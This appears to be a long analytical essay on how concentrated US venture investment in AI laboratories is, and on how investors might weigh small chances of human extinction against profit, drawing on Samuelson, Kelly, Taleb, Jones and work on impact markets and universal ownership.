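*Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) supplies the figures below up to June 2026. It is a quarterly report on US venture deals from PitchBook, a data company, and the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body. The nine-month figures come from a newsletter by Dominguez (2026), *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*.

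| Period | US venture investment | Share going to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $358.6 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $215.2 billion | 54% |
| 2025 | $319.2 billion | 65% |
| January to June 2026 | $412.7 billion | 86% |
| January to September 2026 | $515.8 billion | 83% |

If PitchBook has not revised its first-half figures much, subtracting them from the nine-month total leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, of which roughly 69% went to AI. AI's share fell because no laboratory raised a round on the scale of those in the first half. According to *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised a total of $237 billion by the end of May. That is 57% of all US venture investment in the first half. Such figures can overstate the new money, since investors had already promised $15 billion of Anthropic's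 $65 billion round.

An investor who had bought into every US deal in the first half of 2026 in proportion to its size would have joined an estimated 9,646 deals, with 30% of her money in OpenAI and 23% in Anthropic. When holdings are unequal, the sum of their squared shares replaces 1/n in the formula. Even if the companies were all equally risky and independent, her portfolio would be only about as diversified as seven equal holdings.

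Few venture funds own anything like that portfolio, because much of the money came from elsewhere. NVCA (2026) reports that hedge funds, corporations, sovereign wealth funds and other nontraditional investors joined about 30% of US deals in 2025, and that those deals accounted for 83% of the money invested. AI companies made up 43% of US deals by number in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2025. Smaller deals also remain plentiful. PitchBook (2026) estimates that 5,012 US deals closed in the third quarter, its second-highest quarterly count on record. A typical small fund is probably much less concentrated than the dollar totals suggest, though many of its companies may build on the same laboratories' models.

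Worldwide, the concentration is lower but still high. The data firm CB Insights counted $698.3 billion of venture investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). AI companies received 71% of that money, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone received about a third of it. Another data firm, Crunchbase, put the total for the same period at $679 billion and AI's share of third-quarter investment at 64%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026). These totals include the US deals.

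Exits, the sales and stock market listings that turn shares into money, depended even more on one company. US venture-backed exits totaled $2.19 trillion in the first half of 2026. SpaceX's listing at about $1.7 trillion and its $250 billion purchase of xAI accounted for about nine tenths of that. These figures measure what the companies were worth at exit, which is far more than the cash investors received. SpaceX also agreed to buy the coding startup Cursor for $60 billion, entirely in its own shares. Cursor's investors will therefore remain exposed to SpaceX until they can sell those shares.

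Other routes to an exit are limited. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) reports that only 18 venture-backed US companies went public in the third quarter and that several prominent listings are on hold. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026). A fund that has invested in a different AI company may still need OpenAI's listing to go well, because the listing's reception will influence what buyers will pay for other AI companies.

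Limited partners can have more money in one company than they realize. Suppose a pension fund commits $10 million to each of five venture funds, and each venture fund puts 30% of its money into the same laboratory. The pension fund has hired five managers but has $15 million of its $50 million in one company. Limited partners are also choosing from fewer managers. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) reports that five firms took 73.1% of the money committed to US venture funds in the first quarter of 2026. Market totals do not show how much a particular pension fund's investments overlap, so the pension fund needs to combine the holdings of all its venture funds to calculate this.

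The pension fund's ordinary shares may add to the exposure. In *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, Kyle Stanford (2025) notes that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, made up 39.7% of its value in November 2025. He questions whether venture capital still diversifies an institution's portfolio when public and private markets both depend so heavily on AI.

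### Whether the concentration is a mistake

Concentration could be a reasonable response to a steeper power law, meaning one with a smaller tail exponent. If one or two laboratories end up with most of the profits from AI, missing them will cost more than overpaying for them. SpaceX's listing alone was worth more than all US venture-backed listings since 2016 combined, which came to about $1.5 trillion. The combined valuation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Databricks, which makes data and AI software, rose from $783 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.95 trillion by the end of May 2026, although that gain was still on paper.

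Stanford also cautions against treating AI as a single sector. Companies in medicine, law and manufacturing may all use it but have different customers and different reasons to fail. If AI becomes part of most new businesses, even a fund that spreads its money across many industries will hold mostly AI companies.

But a steeper power law justifies holding fewer companies only if investors can identify the winners in advance. If they cannot, it is a reason to hold more, as in Othman's simulations, because missing the best company means forgoing a larger return.

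A high purchase price also limits how much one success can return. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, a twentyfold return would require the company to be worth more than $19 trillion, over half of what the US economy produces in a year. Investors in a round that size can do well with a much smaller multiple, but one success then covers the losses from far fewer failures. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) finds that in Series D and later rounds, which mature startups raise, outcomes cluster closer to the median and investors need exceptionally large exits. The early-stage returns that made the power law famous are therefore weak support for putting most of the money into the largest late rounds.

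Stanford thinks an AI bubble is likely, pointing to the sharp rise in prices and investors' fear of missing out, but he accepts that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI may still become major winners. Both could happen, because a technology can succeed while most of the companies selling it disappoint investors who paid high prices. In the first half of 2026, the median AI company raising a Series D or later round was valued at $4.25 billion before the new investment, compared with $644 million for other companies at that stage.

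Some investors may have good reasons to invest that have little to do with the return on their shares. Corporate investors took part in only 21% of US deals in the first half of 2026, but those deals included the largest and made up 83% of deal value. A chip maker or cloud company that invests in a laboratory may get much of the money back as orders, which can make the deal worthwhile even if the shares do badly. Stanford describes the resulting economy as somewhat circular. If a laboratory cuts its spending, its suppliers earn less and have less to invest in laboratories, so this arrangement makes laboratories and suppliers more likely to lose money at the same time.

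Most of the gains from AI companies are unrealized, so it is too early to tell whether these companies as a group have a smaller tail exponent. Concentrating in AI is easiest to justify for early investors who own many AI companies at modest prices. It is much harder to justify for limited partners who reach the same late rounds through several managers. Each manager may be acting sensibly, since missing the biggest winner could make it hard to raise another fund, but the limited partners can end up with a portfolio they would not have chosen.

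### A failed company, a crash and a catastrophe

When one company fails, the 20-company fund loses $5 million and the other 19 companies carry on. Venture portfolios handle this diversifiable risk well.

A collapse in AI valuations would reduce the value of many holdings at once. Stanford and his PitchBook colleagues expect that if public AI companies' share prices fell sharply, investors would mark down private ones too and become less willing to fund them. Markdowns can be severe. For example, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 resell at a 59.1% discount.

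A pension fund with $10 billion might hold $600 million in private AI companies and $2 billion in the ten largest listed US companies. If the private companies lost 59% of their value and the listed ones lost 30%, the fund would lose about $950 million. Retirees' benefits might be at risk, but the fund would still have about $9 billion and could buy shares in the next generation of companies at lower prices.

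Debt could spread a crash further. US startups borrowed $64.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including a $20 billion refinancing by SpaceX. The most mature companies borrowed more than $54 billion of that. CoreWeave rents out AI data centres, and Dominguez cites a report that its bonds yield 15%, a sign that lenders already see a serious risk of default. Defaults could hurt banks and credit funds and contribute to a recession. But the data centres would still exist, new owners could buy them cheaply, and the engineers could go on working.

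A physical catastrophe destroys what companies need to operate, as well as the value of their shares. If an attack disabled electricity grids for months, or a pandemic killed a large part of the workforce, a software company, a farm and a hospital could all fail together even though they were unrelated investments. Owning companies outside AI protects a fund against an AI crash, but it does little if no company has power or staff. Investment can eventually resume if enough people and equipment survive, but it cannot resume after human extinction.

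AI could contribute to a crash or a catastrophe, but for nearly opposite reasons. Valuations would probably collapse if AI turned out to be less useful than investors expected. A catastrophe would be more likely if AI systems became very powerful and someone misused them or lost control of them. News that AI works better than expected would make a crash less likely, but it wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely and might make one more likely.

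The correlation test is almost useless for detecting the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the 20 companies are otherwise independent, but there is a one in a thousand chance of an event that destroys all of them. This raises the correlation between any two companies from zero to about 0.00005, far too little for a manager to detect in past returns, which probably contain no such event anyway. The catastrophe would also look like an ordinary bad result in the fund's accounts, because the fund would collect nothing, just as it does in the 36% of cases where all 20 companies fail for separate reasons.

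## Adding a failure that ends everything

An investor who backs 100 unrelated ventures, each with a 1% chance of bankruptcy, loses one of them on average, and the other 99 carry on. Suppose instead that each venture, perhaps because it engineers a different dangerous virus, has an independent 1% chance of causing human extinction. Humanity survives only if none of them does, and the chance of that is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

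Adding ventures makes the first portfolio steadier and the second more dangerous:

| Ventures | Average share that go bankrupt | Standard deviation of that share | Chance of survival if each failure would end the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.1 percentage points | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 percentage point | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.3 percentage points | 0.004% |

This assumes that every new venture brings its own danger. If an investor spreads the same money over more ventures, and the danger of each shrinks in proportion to its funding, the total danger hardly changes. Twenty ventures with a 1% risk each leave an 82% chance of survival, and so do 100 ventures with a 0.2% risk each.

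The ventures may also share a single danger. Suppose they all build on the same AI system, which has a 1% chance of causing extinction whatever its customers do. An investor faces that 1% chance whether they hold one of the ventures or all 100, so diversification doesn't change the risk.

### Repeating a small risk

Extinction risks also compound over time. If a laboratory develops ten successive versions of a technology, and each has a 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of ruin. By the 35th version, ruin is more likely than not.

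Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that someone who keeps accepting a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1, even if each risk looks reasonable on its own. In their example of a one in ten thousand chance, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 7,000 exposures.

The result holds if the risk at each step stays above some fixed level. But if the first version carries a 2% risk and each later version carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 4% however many versions follow. So the long-run danger depends heavily on whether developers learn to control the technology faster than it becomes more powerful.

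In ordinary betting, people often assume that repeating a bet removes its risk. The economist Paul Samuelson called this a fallacy in his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*. He had offered his lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused a single toss but said he would accept 100, because the law of averages would then favour him. His chance of losing money over 100 tosses would be only about 1 in 2,300. But his largest possible loss would rise from $100 to $10,000, and the standard deviation of his total winnings would rise from $150 to $1,500.

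The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* explains that Samuelson's argument works backwards from the last toss. After 99 tosses, the colleague would face a single toss, which he dislikes, so he should refuse it. The 99th toss then becomes the last, so he should refuse that too, and so on back to the first. The argument assumes that he would dislike a single toss however much he had already won or lost. Someone willing to risk $100 after winning a few thousand could reasonably refuse a single toss but accept the series.

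Samuelson also rejected the idea that an insurance company reduces its risk by insuring more ships. Each extra ship adds to the total the company might have to pay. An insurer becomes safer by sharing the same ships with other insurers, so that each bears a small part of any loss. The $100 million fund did something similar when it spread its money over 100 companies instead of 20. Extinction can't be divided into small shares, so this method doesn't work for it. And while more tosses made an overall loss less likely for Samuelson's colleague, more steps make extinction more likely.

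### Double or nothing with the Earth

The economist Tyler Cowen put an extreme version of the problem to Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of FTX, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded on January 6, 2022. Bankman-Fried had described himself as a follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the total happiness they produce. He felt strongly that such a person should be neutral about risk to social welfare and care only about the average outcome. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

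Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the two Earths were in universes that could not interact. Otherwise, people might have settled the second planet anyway, and the copy would add less than a whole Earth's value. On that assumption, he did not object to playing repeatedly. Cowen suggested that this would lead to nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

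Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22. But the chance that anything remains is 0.51^10, or 0.12%, and in that case there are 1,024 Earths. After 100 rounds the expected number is 7.2, and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10^30. A player who cares only about the expected number never has a reason to stop, because one more round always raises it by 2%.

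Cowen compared this to the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a game whose average prize is infinite although almost everyone who plays wins very little. One way to justify refusing the wager is to deny that 1,024 Earths are worth 1,024 times as much as one. If value grew with the square root of the number of Earths, doubling them would multiply value by only 1.41, and the game would need at least a 71% chance of success to be worth playing. Someone who believes that value grows in proportion to the number of Earths has to accept the wager, along with near-certain extinction if it is repeated enough times.

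Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding FTX customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). His answer to a thought experiment does not explain the fraud and could be right despite it. The wager is a useful test because it removes the protection that makes venture investing work. If the 20-company fund finds no winner, its limited partners can invest again, but Cowen's player stakes everything in every round.

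### Staking only part of the money

A gambler who wins 51% of coin flips at even odds can grow her money by betting only a little of it on each flip. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the fraction of her money to bet for the fastest long-run growth.

Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on each toss. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 - f. Over many tosses she wins about 51% of the time, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per toss by about

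0.51 ln(1 + f) + 0.49 ln(1 - f)

The expected logarithm of wealth is largest when 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 - f), where f is the fraction of wealth staked. This gives f = 0.51 - 0.49, or 2%. For any even-odds bet with probability p of winning, the best fraction to stake is 2p - 1.

At a 2% stake, her wealth grows by about 0.02% per toss and takes about 3,500 tosses to double. At 4%, her gains and losses roughly cancel. At 10%, her wealth shrinks by about 0.3% per toss, and at 100%, her first loss wipes her out. Yet her expected wealth rises with the stake up to 100%, because the average includes very unlikely winning streaks that end in enormous fortunes.

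The rule assumes that the gambler knows the odds, can make many independent bets, can stake any fraction of her wealth and reinvests her winnings. Elm Wealth (2016) notes that it also implicitly assumes log utility, meaning that her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth. A person who minds losses more than log utility implies should stake less.

For bets that aren't at even odds, the stake is p - (1 - p)/b, where b is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. Each of the risky companies in the running example has a 5% chance of returning 60 times the money. If one of them were the only bet on offer, the stake would be 3.4% of an investor's wealth. A pension fund normally has a far smaller share of its wealth in any one startup.

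Humanity can't stake just 2% of itself in Cowen's game; it has to stake everything or not play. The Kelly rule would then forbid playing unless winning were certain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no finite prize can offset that. This result depends on the choice of a logarithm, however, and someone who places a finite value on the loss might accept a small enough risk.

### The ruin argument and its limits

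Taleb and colleagues reach a similar refusal through a different argument. Their precautionary principle forbids an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and the people who propose the action must supply the proof. The principle applies only to harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be reversed.

They measure harm by how much it destroys and how long the destruction lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they treat the harm as infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh, so they conclude that cost-benefit analysis no longer applies.

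A common objection is that nobody could cross a road under such a rule. Taleb and colleagues reply that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else, and that others may learn from her mistake. They think technology improves through local failures. They allow ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because they consider its accidents local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which could spread uncontrollably.

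They also argue that doubts about a scientific model are a reason for more caution. Suppose an engineer believes that the damage from a project follows a bell curve, and that ruin lies five standard deviations above the average. She would put the chance of ruin at about 3 in 10 million. If the true spread is twice as wide as she thinks, ruin is only two and a half standard deviations away, and the chance of ruin is about 0.6%. The expected damage is the same in both cases, but ruin is more than 20,000 times as likely in the second.

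The claim that the harm is infinite is harder to defend. The Earth will not stay habitable forever, so the future that extinction would destroy may be immense but finite, and a sufficiently small risk to it could be worth taking. If the harm were infinite, the principle would often fail to rank the choices. Refusing a technology can also leave some chance of extinction, for example from a pandemic that the technology would have stopped, and both choices would then have an infinite expected loss. Even Bankman-Fried told Cowen that expected-value reasoning goes badly wrong with infinite quantities.

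A more defensible version compares the chance of extinction under each choice. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) puts the background risk from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about one in a billion per year, give or take a factor of ten. At that rate, a single step with a 2% chance of extinction carries as much risk as about 20 million years of natural hazards.

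Human-made hazards are probably larger, though nobody can measure them well. Suppose they carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a new technology would remove them but carry a one-time 2% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving 20 years would be about the same with or without it. The chance of surviving a century would be 98% with the technology and about 90% without it, so refusing it would be more dangerous. This holds only if the technology removes the old hazards and adds no continuing ones.

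Refusing a technology can also lead to deaths without risking extinction. Supporters of genetically modified crops say the crops could reduce hunger. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They blame hunger on bad policy, and say the corn that the United States turns into ethanol could feed two thirds of a billion people. The risk is unnecessary if better policies could feed people, but if governments won't adopt those policies, refusing the crops will lead to deaths. The comparison also holds only if the crops could cause global ruin, which their supporters deny.

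### How much risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He stresses that the risk figures are made up.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year at a 1% risk of extinction therefore carries an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so running it is worthwhile. If the risk were 2% a year, the expected loss would be 12%, and society should never switch the AI on.

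At a 1% risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines as people get richer. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the value of life rises slowly. Society would therefore run the AI for 40 years, until consumption was 55 times higher, and accept a one in three chance of extinction in that time.

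Economists describe this with a risk aversion coefficient, which is 1 for log utility. At a coefficient of 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, and satisfaction has an upper limit. Society would then stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. In the model, each further step becomes less attractive as people grow richer, which is one answer to the worry that accepting each small risk leads inevitably to ruin.

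In a second model, extinction happens either immediately or not at all. Jones calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

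The 7.1% for infinite consumption looks surprisingly low. At a coefficient of 2, Jones's figures put satisfaction at 6 units today, with a ceiling of 7. Unlimited wealth would add only one unit, while extinction would lose all seven. One seventh is about 14%, and that halves to roughly 7% because incomes would have grown by 2% a year without AI.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. Jones discounts future welfare at an effective rate of 2% a year, half of which comes from mortality. If AI cut mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, the rate would fall to 1.5%, and a steady stream of welfare would be worth a third more. A 25% chance of losing the stream would cancel that gain, and the extra consumption raises the acceptable risk to 29%.

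Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Without any improvement in mortality, discounting the future less lowers it, because extinction destroys more. Jones finds an acceptable risk of about 91% at coefficients of 2 and 3 when mortality halves, which lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05% and makes the future eleven times as valuable. He also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality means permanently faster population growth. But even with a fixed number of births, a utilitarian who ignored discounting would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

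In these results, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. His comparison also leaves out the option of delaying AI. If AI would halve mortality, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.5% of the population. Leaving the consumption gains aside, a year of safety research that cut the extinction risk by more than half a percentage point would save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay.

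Slower benefits weaken the case further. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the tasks AI can't yet do will hold back growth, while its risks may arrive early, for example if someone uses a very capable AI to hack the financial system. If AI raised growth to only 5% in the first model, the gain would be smaller than the 6% loss, and the AI would not be worth running even at a 1% risk.

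*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that more than 2,500 AI researchers were surveyed about the risk, and their median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates are guesses about something that has never happened. They are above the 4.9% and 1.9% limits for faster growth alone, and well below the limits with longer lives.

In the same paper, Jones suggests that societies spend too little on making AI safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of that output on safety every year, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are scenarios in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

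### Why a good record reveals so little

Investors usually judge a strategy by its past results, but those results can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Databases of venture funds have a milder version of this problem. They tend to overstate the industry's performance if failed funds drop out, though a careful researcher can go back and find those funds.

Suppose an investor has backed 20 ventures that seemed dangerous, and nothing terrible has happened. If she began by thinking it equally likely that the ventures were harmless or that each had a 10% chance of ending the world, she might now be 89% confident that they were harmless. If the alternative was a 1% chance each, her confidence would rise only from 50% to 55%. She would need about 300 such ventures without a disaster to rule out a 1% risk per venture at the usual 95% confidence level.

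The record may be even weaker evidence than that. Nobody could have observed extinction, so some philosophers argue that survival alone should not change her opinion. Others answer that survival is still evidence of safety, because it was less likely if the ventures were dangerous. On either view, a spotless record is compatible with a risk of 1% or 2% per venture.

Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about Russian roulette, which doesn't become safer because the last player survived. They apply this reasoning less strictly to nature, treating the Earth's survival through billions of years of natural variation as strong evidence that natural risks are negligible. Billions of years is a much larger sample than one player's turn, but people could only have found themselves on a planet that survived.

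*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* describes a way around this problem that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2005. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that had formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. The one-in-a-billion figure for natural risk comes from this argument, so it doesn't rest only on the Earth's survival.

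No comparable method exists for a new technology, because there is no equivalent of the older planets to compare. The most useful evidence comes from failures that stopped short of catastrophe, such as a virus that escaped from a laboratory but died out, or a safety test in which a system behaved dangerously. People survive these failures and can describe what went wrong. A fund's past returns don't include this evidence, so an investor would have to ask the companies for their accident reports and test results.

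## Working out what each investor stands to lose

Suppose an investor has read a company's accident reports and thinks that funding the company would add one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. Whether this deters her depends on what she counts as a loss. If she counts only the $5 million she would invest, she would lose no more from human extinction than from the company's bankruptcy.

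### Why extinction can look like a bankruptcy

An analyst would value one of the risky companies in the $100 million fund at its average payoff of $15 million. That figure stays the same even if the company's 95% chance of failure includes a 1% chance that it kills everyone, because the fund collects nothing either way.

A more careful analyst would also count the fund's other 19 companies, which extinction would destroy. Together they are worth $285 million on average, so a 1% chance of losing them costs the fund $2.85 million. Including this loss may not change the decision. The founder's riskier plan in the earlier example raised the company's average payoff by $3 million, so if it also carried a 1% chance of extinction, the fund would still gain $150,000 on average.

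If humanity went extinct, the limited partners would lose far more than their stake in the venture fund. A pension fund with 1% of its assets in venture capital would also lose the other 99%, and its members would die. The venture fund's accounts cover only its own assets, so they omit these other losses.

### The break-even risk

An investor can bring these losses in with a short calculation. Let G be the profit she expects from the deal, averaged over every outcome, with extinction entered as the loss of her stake. Let W be the rest of her wealth, and L the money value she places on her own survival. If the deal adds a probability p of extinction, it earns her G on average and costs her p(W + L). She breaks even when the two are equal:

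p = G/(W + L)

If her forecast of G assumes that the world survives, as most profit forecasts do, the true limit is somewhat lower than this answer, because she would also lose her stake and the profit in an extinction. The formula also treats losing $10 billion as exactly ten times as bad as losing $1 billion, so an investor who dreads ruin should accept less risk than it allows.

Suppose two investors are each considering a hypothetical deal with an expected profit of $2 billion. One has $10 billion of other assets and the other has $2 trillion. L is zero for both, meaning that each ignores her own death.

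| Added extinction risk | Average loss with $10 billion of other assets | Average loss with $2 trillion of other assets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | $200 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| 1% | $100 million | $20 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $400 billion |

The smaller investor breaks even at a 20% risk of extinction and the larger one at 0.1%. If the $2 billion forecast ignored extinction, the smaller investor's limit would fall below 17% and the larger one's would hardly move. At any risk between the two limits, they would disagree about the deal even if they agreed on every fact about the company.

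Neither limit is strict by ordinary moral standards. With more than 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means at least 8 million expected deaths. The deal therefore earns at most $250 per expected death at the larger investor's limit, and about $1.25 at the smaller investor's.

Splitting the deal makes each investor more cautious. If ten investors with $10 billion each take equal shares, each expects a profit of $200 million, and the break-even risk falls from 20% to 2%. Each would lose a tenth as much as before in a bankruptcy, but would still lose everything if humanity went extinct. This assumes that the deal would fall through if any one of them refused. If someone else would supply the money, a refusal might not reduce the risk.

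### The general partner's own stake

A fund that makes a $2 billion profit pays $400 million in carried interest. Suppose eight partners share it equally, so each expects $50 million, and one of them has $200 million of other wealth. If she ignores her own death, she breaks even at a 25% risk of extinction, a higher limit than the investor with $10 billion has.

Her limit drops once she puts a value on her life, and how far it drops depends heavily on that value. The $10 million that US agencies use is small next to her fortune, so it barely changes the result. But that figure reflects how ordinary people trade money against small risks, and a rich person can usually pay more for safety. If she would demand $10 million to accept a 1% chance of death, her L is $1 billion.

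| What the partner counts | What she stands to lose | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Her other wealth | $200 million | 25% |
| Also her own life, at $10 million | $210 million | 24% |
| Also her own life, at $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 4.2% |
| Also three relatives, at $1 billion each | $4.2 billion | 1.2% |
| Also everyone else alive, at $100 each | About $804 billion | 0.006% |

Many people will take a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay but would refuse any sum for certain death. L is taken from small risks, so it is not a price at which she would agree to die, and it is a poor guide to a 25% risk. The last three rows of the table are therefore more meaningful than the first two.

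Even slight concern for strangers outweighs an investor's other losses, because there are so many strangers. If the partner values each stranger's life at $100, the highest extinction risk she would accept is about 1 in 16,000. If she valued every life at $10 million, as US agencies do, it would be less than one in a billion.

If humanity went extinct, a pension fund's members would lose their lives as well as their pensions. Suppose the investor with $10 billion is a pension fund with 100,000 members. Valuing each life at $10 million would add $1 trillion to the loss and lower the fund's limit from 20% to about 0.2%. Trustees who think only about members' pensions would leave out that $1 trillion.

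Judging by these figures, few investors would knowingly accept a large chance of killing themselves and their families for an ordinary profit. Those who do fund dangerous work probably think the risk is much smaller than critics claim, or expect others to go ahead without them. Some may also hope the technology will lengthen their lives, which would add to G and so raise the limit.

### How a floor of zero funds harmful projects

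Ofer and Cotton-Barratt examined a similar problem in charity funding in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). In an impact market, funders pay for charitable projects after seeing how they turned out. Investors fund the projects up front in exchange for certificates, which they hope to sell to those funders later. If a project does harm, its certificates are worth nothing, the same as if it had achieved nothing.

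Suppose a project costs $50,000. It has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good, a 10% chance of doing $5 million worth of harm, and otherwise has no effect. If funders pay the full value of a success, the certificates are worth $100,000 on average, and an investor can expect to double her money. The public loses $400,000 on average, even before counting the cost of the project. The certificates will sell even if everyone in the market knows this. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, can't correct the problem. As one reply to the post explains, $100,000 is the right price for the certificates, so anyone betting on a lower price would lose money on average.

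Ofer and Cotton-Barratt add that the future funder willing to pay the most sets the price, so careful funders can do little to lower it. Hindsight makes this worse, because a reckless project that succeeds by luck will look wiser afterwards than it was. They are especially worried about projects that could contribute to human extinction, such as dangerous experiments in virology or machine learning.

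A team that was building an impact market, including Denis Drescher, replied that ordinary financial markets and prize contests already have this mismatch between what investors earn and what the public gains or loses. The team also expected large benefits, because if only a tenth of projects succeed, funders who pay afterwards have a tenth as many to assess, and a much wider group of investors can look for promising ones. Venture capital does have this mismatch, as FTX's collapse showed when it hurt customers as well as investors, but the fact that other markets share the mismatch doesn't make it any less harmful.

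Supporters of impact markets have suggested several fixes. Funders could pay no more than a project had seemed worth before it began, though Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that all funders would follow such a complicated rule. Another proposal would make investors put up collateral, which a funder could destroy if the project did harm. Alternatively, investors could buy insurance covering all the damage. Each of these depends on someone surviving to assess the damage and impose the penalty. After extinction, nobody could destroy the collateral or collect on the policy, and the investor would already have lost everything.

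The floor of zero on an investor's return describes her losses better in some catastrophes than in others. An engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people might leave most investors alive and much of their wealth intact, while the fund that paid for the research lost only its stake. The investor's loss would then be capped, as it is in an impact market. In an extinction she would also lose W + L, so she would underestimate her loss only if she considered the deal alone.

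### Investors who own a little of everything

A larger W lowers the break-even risk, so the largest investors might be expected to restrain the rest. A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its wealth follows the whole economy. Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, traces the idea to work by Robert Monks and Nell Minow in the 1990s. His example is an investor who owns both oil and food companies. If the oil companies' emissions damage harvests, the investor may gain by making the oil companies emit less, even though their profits fall.

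Ellen Quigley extends this reasoning to catastrophes in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (2019). She argues that pension funds, endowments and sovereign wealth funds get most of their returns from the general health of the economy, so rare and extreme disasters threaten them more than the failure of any one company. She distinguishes these owners from "universal managers", the large and mainly passive firms that invest on their behalf. In her view, the managers' incentives discourage them from dealing with catastrophic risks, and the owners end up financing conduct that harms the owners themselves.

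*Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield, Quigley and colleagues, 2024) finds legal, ethical, economic and political reasons for institutional investors to try to reduce global risks. It proposes that investors and activists campaign together, including on dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and dangerous applications.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon calls pressure of this kind systematic stewardship. In a passage Gosling quotes, Gordon argues that reducing a risk to the whole market improves investors' returns relative to the risk they bear, so there is "no trade-off of investor welfare for social welfare". If he is right, a manager can press companies to be safer without betraying its clients.

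The break-even formula gives this view some support. An owner with $2 trillion of assets gains $10 billion on average if the chance of extinction falls by half a percentage point. Even if it ignores the value of the lives saved, it should be willing to give up almost that much profit on its AI shares for that reduction.

But the same owner also gains more than others if the dangerous technology works. Suppose a new AI system would raise the value of the owner's other holdings by 1%, or $20 billion, on top of the $2 billion profit from the deal. The owner's break-even risk then rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Because an investor who owns the whole economy shares in both the damage and the benefits, a manager who expects large benefits from AI could use the universal ownership argument to support faster development.

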